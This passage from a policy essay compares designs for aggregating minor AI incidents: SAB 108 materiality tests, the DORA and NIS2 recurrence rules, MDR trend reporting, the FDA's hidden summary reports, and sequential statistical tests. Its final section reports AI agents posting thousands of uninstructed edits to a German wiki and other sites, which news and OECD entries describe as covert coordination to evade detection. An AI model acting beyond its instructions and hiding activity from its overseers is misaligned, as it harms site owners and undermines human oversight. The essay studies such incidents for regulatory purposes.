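SAB 108 therefore requires companies to measure every error both ways and to correct the accounts if either result is material. A company that delays may have more to correct. In year 3 the company could remove the $60 at once, because only $40 of it belongs to earlier years, which is below the $50 line. By year 5 the $80 from earlier years is above the line, so the company must also revise its old figures, even though the error was immaterial in each of those years.

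An incident law could use the same two tests. The company would compare the threshold with the harm a fault has caused since the last check, and with all the harm the fault has caused since it first appeared.

Auditors also guard against errors they have not found by setting a working threshold below the real one, commonly at half to three quarters of it. If $1 million is material, an auditor who looked only for errors of that size could miss two of $700,000, which total $1.4 million. With a working threshold of $600,000, the auditor designs the checks to find both. The auditor could still miss two errors of $550,000, so the lower threshold reduces the risk without removing it.

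For AI incidents, the equivalent is a recording threshold far below the reporting threshold. An insurer that logs only losses above €100,000 can't add up the 40 double payments, because it has no record of them. Logging every loss above €1,000 would let it find them all.

### Adding incidents with one cause

DORA contains the most developed aggregation rule. Recurring incidents that are not major individually count as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

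- They have happened at least twice within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they meet the ordinary criteria for a major incident.

Firms must check for such patterns every month, though the smallest businesses and some other small firms are exempt. The European Commission's reason for the rule is that repeated minor failures can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. According to the EU's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), firms send the information in aggregated form, so they don't have to file a separate report for each loss.

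The insurer might still not have to report. Its €800,000 is far above DORA's €100,000 cost threshold, but a major incident normally has to cross a second threshold as well. Customers who are paid twice seldom complain, no data was lost, and the customers may all live in one country, which leaves duration. If staff took two hours to correct each payment, no single incident passed the 24-hour threshold, but 40 of them lasted 80 hours in total. The regulation gives no method for adding up durations.

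The NIS2 regulation for cloud providers and other digital businesses has a simpler rule. The EU's *Recurring incidents* (2024) sets the same conditions on period and cause, but the incidents together need to cross only the threshold for financial loss, which is at most €500,000. A cloud provider with the insurer's losses would therefore have to report the incidents. But the rule adds up only financial losses. Forty incidents that each slightly damaged a few users' health would still be counted separately, which would be a serious gap in a law about AI.

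Both rules also share the rollover method's weakness. Suppose the double payments come once every six weeks. No six-month period contains more than five of them, and five cost exactly €100,000, which does not exceed DORA's threshold. If the insurer adds up only the losses within six months, which seems to be what the rule means, the fault can continue for four and a half years and cost the full €800,000 without a report. Keeping a running total for each known fault would fix this with little extra work, since the insurer already has the figures.

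### Reporting a rise

The EU (2017) adopted its Medical Device Regulation after scandals over faulty implants. Article 88 requires a manufacturer to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of minor incidents and expected side effects if the increase could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The manufacturer compares the number of incidents with the number it foresaw in its own technical documents, and it chooses the statistical method and observation period itself.

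A rate trigger applies even if the incidents have no common root cause. If an AI scheduling tool for hospitals usually causes 10 minor mix-ups a month and suddenly causes 25, the developer has to report the increase without waiting to find out why it happened.

Some months will have unusually many incidents by chance. If a system is expected to have 10 incidents a month and they are independent, it will have 20 or more in about 0.35% of months. A regulator who checked 100 such systems every month would get about four false alarms a year (1,200 checks × 0.0035). At $5,000 each, they would cost about $20,000.

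Missed problems are a bigger concern. If the true rate doubles to 20 a month, the count reaches 20 in only 53% of months, so the trigger takes about two months on average to go off. If the rate rises by half, to 15, the chance is 12.5% a month and the average wait is eight months. The trigger also works much better for large systems than for small ones:

| Expected events a month | Count that triggers a report | Rise needed | Chance of a false alarm in a month |
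|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Fivefold | 0.37% |
| 10 | 20 | Double | 0.35% |
| 100 | 129 | 29% | 0.30% |

Statistical significance is not a useful filter at the scale of ChatGPT. When the expected number is 500,000 people a week, chance moves the count by only about 700, so a rise of 3,000 would be highly significant even though it is only 0.6%. A small change in how OpenAI's software labels conversations could easily have a larger effect. For very large systems, the regulator therefore has to decide how big a rise matters.

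The calculation also assumes that events are independent, but they often aren't. A news story about a chatbot can prompt hundreds of complaints about things that happened months earlier, and a bad update can affect many users on the same day. Real counts therefore vary more than calculated. A regulator should set the trigger from a system's past record where one exists.

### Summaries, and a database that doctors could not search

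A third design is the periodic summary, in which companies report minor incidents only as totals. This avoids the insurer's problem, because any reader can understand a quarterly table entry such as "double payments: 24, total cost €480,000" without explanation.

Reporting small incidents in summary form can hide them from people outside the regulator, as happened with medical devices in the United States. From the late 1990s until 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of certain devices send summaries of well-understood malfunctions and injuries instead of separate reports. The summaries went into an internal database, and most of the doctors and researchers who searched the public one did not know that anything was missing.

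Kaiser Health News reported in March 2019 that the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers from 2016, while the internal one contained nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public record would have concluded that staplers hardly ever failed. The FDA ended the programme within months and published the old data, which covered more than five million incidents.

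The FDA could have published the totals from the start, so adding up the reports did not cause this failure. Summaries under its newer scheme for malfunctions go into the public database. An AI law that allows summaries should also make them public, or at least the number of incidents by type and product.

### Finding the people who suffer most

The total number of incidents can stay normal while one group suffers far more than the rest. Gomez and colleagues note that developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness but do not use this information when they rate an incident's severity. Many systems collect individual reports without deliberately trying to combine them, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) concludes that these systems seem to have had little effect beyond the reports themselves.

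Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a method for finding such groups from the reports alone. It compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system. Let μ₀ be the group's share of users, μ its share of reports, and β a multiple that the regulator chooses. The method flags the group when there is strong evidence that

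μ > β × μ₀

If women over 65 are 10% of a chatbot's users and β is 2, the regulator checks whether they file more than 20% of the reports.

An analyst who repeats an ordinary statistical test after every new report will eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues avoid this with sequential tests, which remain valid however often the analyst looks. One of them works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each report arrives, bets part of the money that the report will come from the group. The odds make the bets fair if the group files 20% of reports. If the analyst bets 10% of the money each time, for example, it grows by 40% when a report comes from the group and shrinks by 10% when it does not. When the group's share is 20%, each bet multiplies the money by an average of 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the analyst gains nothing on average.

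A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning $1 into $290, so if the analyst's money reaches $290, the group's true share is very probably above 20%. If the true share is 40%, the money reaches $290 after about 80 reports. An analyst who watches 29 groups, with the same target for each, has at most a 10% chance of ever wrongly flagging any of them, because 29 × 1/290 = 0.1. Dai and colleagues' version also adjusts the stake as reports come in, so that the money grows faster.

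Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. Researchers already knew that young men faced the highest risk. With 29 groups by age and sex, the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the test and on β. Those reports arrived between late February and late April 2021. The tests needed far fewer reports than the studies that established the pattern, but Dai and colleagues knew which side effect to look for. Anyone monitoring every possible side effect would need stronger evidence for each one.

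A group may be overrepresented among reports because it suffers more harm or because its members report harm more readily. If a group is overrepresented by a factor of β and files at most *b* times as many reports per harmful event as the average, its risk is at least β/*b* times the average. For example, a group that is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75 and reports at most 25% more readily than average has at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk. The regulator has to estimate *b* from a source other than the reports.

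In a second, harder experiment, Dai and colleagues used records of American mortgage applications from 2019 to simulate complaints from rejected applicants, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They wanted to find groups in which financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. With β at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on who was most likely to complain. The groups it found faced such refusals about 1.7 times as often as average. With β at 1.8, the test needed about 4,600 to 16,400 complaints.

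A second, faster test was less reliable. When applicants in poor financial health complained most, it sometimes flagged groups with hardly any extra risk, and in one setting the flagged groups' average risk was only 5% above normal. A regulator should therefore treat a flag as a reason to request the company's records, which can show whether the harm is real.

The method suits harms such as discrimination by a recruitment system, which rejected applicants can't detect from their own cases alone. It also works well when publicity increases complaints, since a news story that doubles complaints from every group leaves each group's share the same.

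### What counts as the same cause

Under any rule that adds up incidents with the same cause, the total depends on how broadly the company describes that cause. If the company says its chatbot gave bad advice because "the model makes mistakes", every error it has ever recorded counts toward one incident. If it says the cause was that "version 4.1 confuses two heart drugs in Portuguese", few errors are added together.

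The word "apparent" in the EU rules helps, because a firm cannot avoid adding up its incidents by leaving an investigation unfinished. Gomez and colleagues would also group incidents by shared technical faults, model capabilities or circumstances, with a different period for each. This would cover the Grok images, which came from thousands of unconnected users who exploited the same feature.

One definition of a "widespread infringement" in EU law already does without root causes. The European Commission (2025) quotes it in draft guidance on the AI Act. It covers harm to people's collective interests with common features, such as the same unlawful practice, by the same operator in at least three member states at the same time. A law on AI incidents could presume a common cause when one system repeatedly produces the same kind of harm, and let the company rebut this with evidence. It would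 then be very hard for the insurer to show that its 40 double payments came from 40 different faults.

### Who can see the pattern

Suppose the faulty agent had worked for 40 insurers and cost each €20,000. No insurer would have a pattern to report, and the developer might not know about any of the losses. The total loss of €800,000 would appear only if somebody collected the figures from all 40. The bookkeeping company's clients were in the same position. A developer could require its business customers to report losses above a small amount, but customers who fear publicity may not comply.

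Patterns that span several developers are even harder to detect. Gomez and Machado conclude that detecting them would require shared definitions, compatible records and agreements to exchange data. Even these measures would not always be enough, because some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and intelligence agencies and journalists found them instead.

A regulator that receives every developer's summaries is well placed to find such patterns, provided that companies have to send them. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue that reporting systems can expose misuse and failures that become visible only through repeated use. But they would start by requiring reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave milder ones to voluntary reporting. This keeps costs down and may build trust. However, evidence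 of patterns of small harms would then depend on which companies and users chose to report, and a rise in reports might show only that more of them had started reporting.

### Missing denominators and comfortable baselines

A rate trigger has to account for how much people use a system, which NHTSA's crash counts do not. If a chatbot's incidents stay at 10 a month while half its users leave, incidents per user have doubled, but no trigger based on counts will go off. Developers should therefore report the number of users and hours of use with every incident total.

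The method of Dai and colleagues also requires each group's share of the users. Vaccines are among the best-documented products, yet Dai and colleagues still had to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated, because the government published coverage by age and by sex but not by both together. Few AI companies know as much about their users, and privacy is a good reason not to collect this information.

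Critics of rate triggers also object that a baseline normalises existing harm. Under Article 88, the manufacturer sets the baseline. A draft of *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, describes what happens when a new type of minor incident appears. The manufacturer analyses it, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and adds it to its documents. From then on the event "becomes expected", and only an increase requires a trend report. If OpenAI's first estimate became the baseline, 500,000 people a week could show signs of a crisis indefinitely without triggering a trend report.

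A moving baseline makes this worse. If a harm grows by 2% a month and the developer compares each month only with the one before, the change will usually look like noise, even though the harm doubles in three years.

The two tests in SAB 108 suggest requiring a developer to report both an abnormal rise in harm, which corresponds to the year's error, and a total level of harm above a fixed limit, which corresponds to the accumulated error. To avoid constant reporting, the developer could report a continuing breach of the limit once and then explain each year what it has done about it. The regulator should set the limit, because a developer would have a reason to set it too high.

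### The German wiki, counted three ways

The events on the German wiki count as one incident by cause, about 18,000 by post, and at least three by entry in the OECD's monitor of AI news, which uses AI to write its entries. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the beginning to May 2023, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to the spring of 2024, but the events began in 2026. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges them with the attack on Hugging Face.

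The EU's rules for adding up recurring incidents would not have made the posts reportable. All the posts plausibly had one cause and fell within six months, but they cost almost nothing. Even if cleaning up each post had cost OpenAI €1, the total would have been about €18,000.

A rate trigger would have worked very well here, but nobody applied one. The wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years, so even three in a month would have been a large rise. According to the programmer Simon Willison, agents began to post there on 24 May, a human moderator noticed on 2 June and removed what looked like spam, and activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in the following week. The moderator could see the rise but had no duty to report it and no easy way to tell whose agents were responsible. OpenAI could have set its own trigger by counting its agents' uninstructed posts to outside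 websites. That trigger would have gone off by mid-June at the latest, whereas outside researchers discovered the activity in late August, according to Reuters.

With quarterly summaries, the June explosion would have appeared in the second-quarter figures, which a regulator might have received in July. The six reports OpenAI published in September covered the previous six months, but six cases it chose itself do not show how often such incidents happen.

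None of these designs covers incidents that no company has acknowledged. By 10 September, volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the sites had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers usually could not tell which company's agents had written them.
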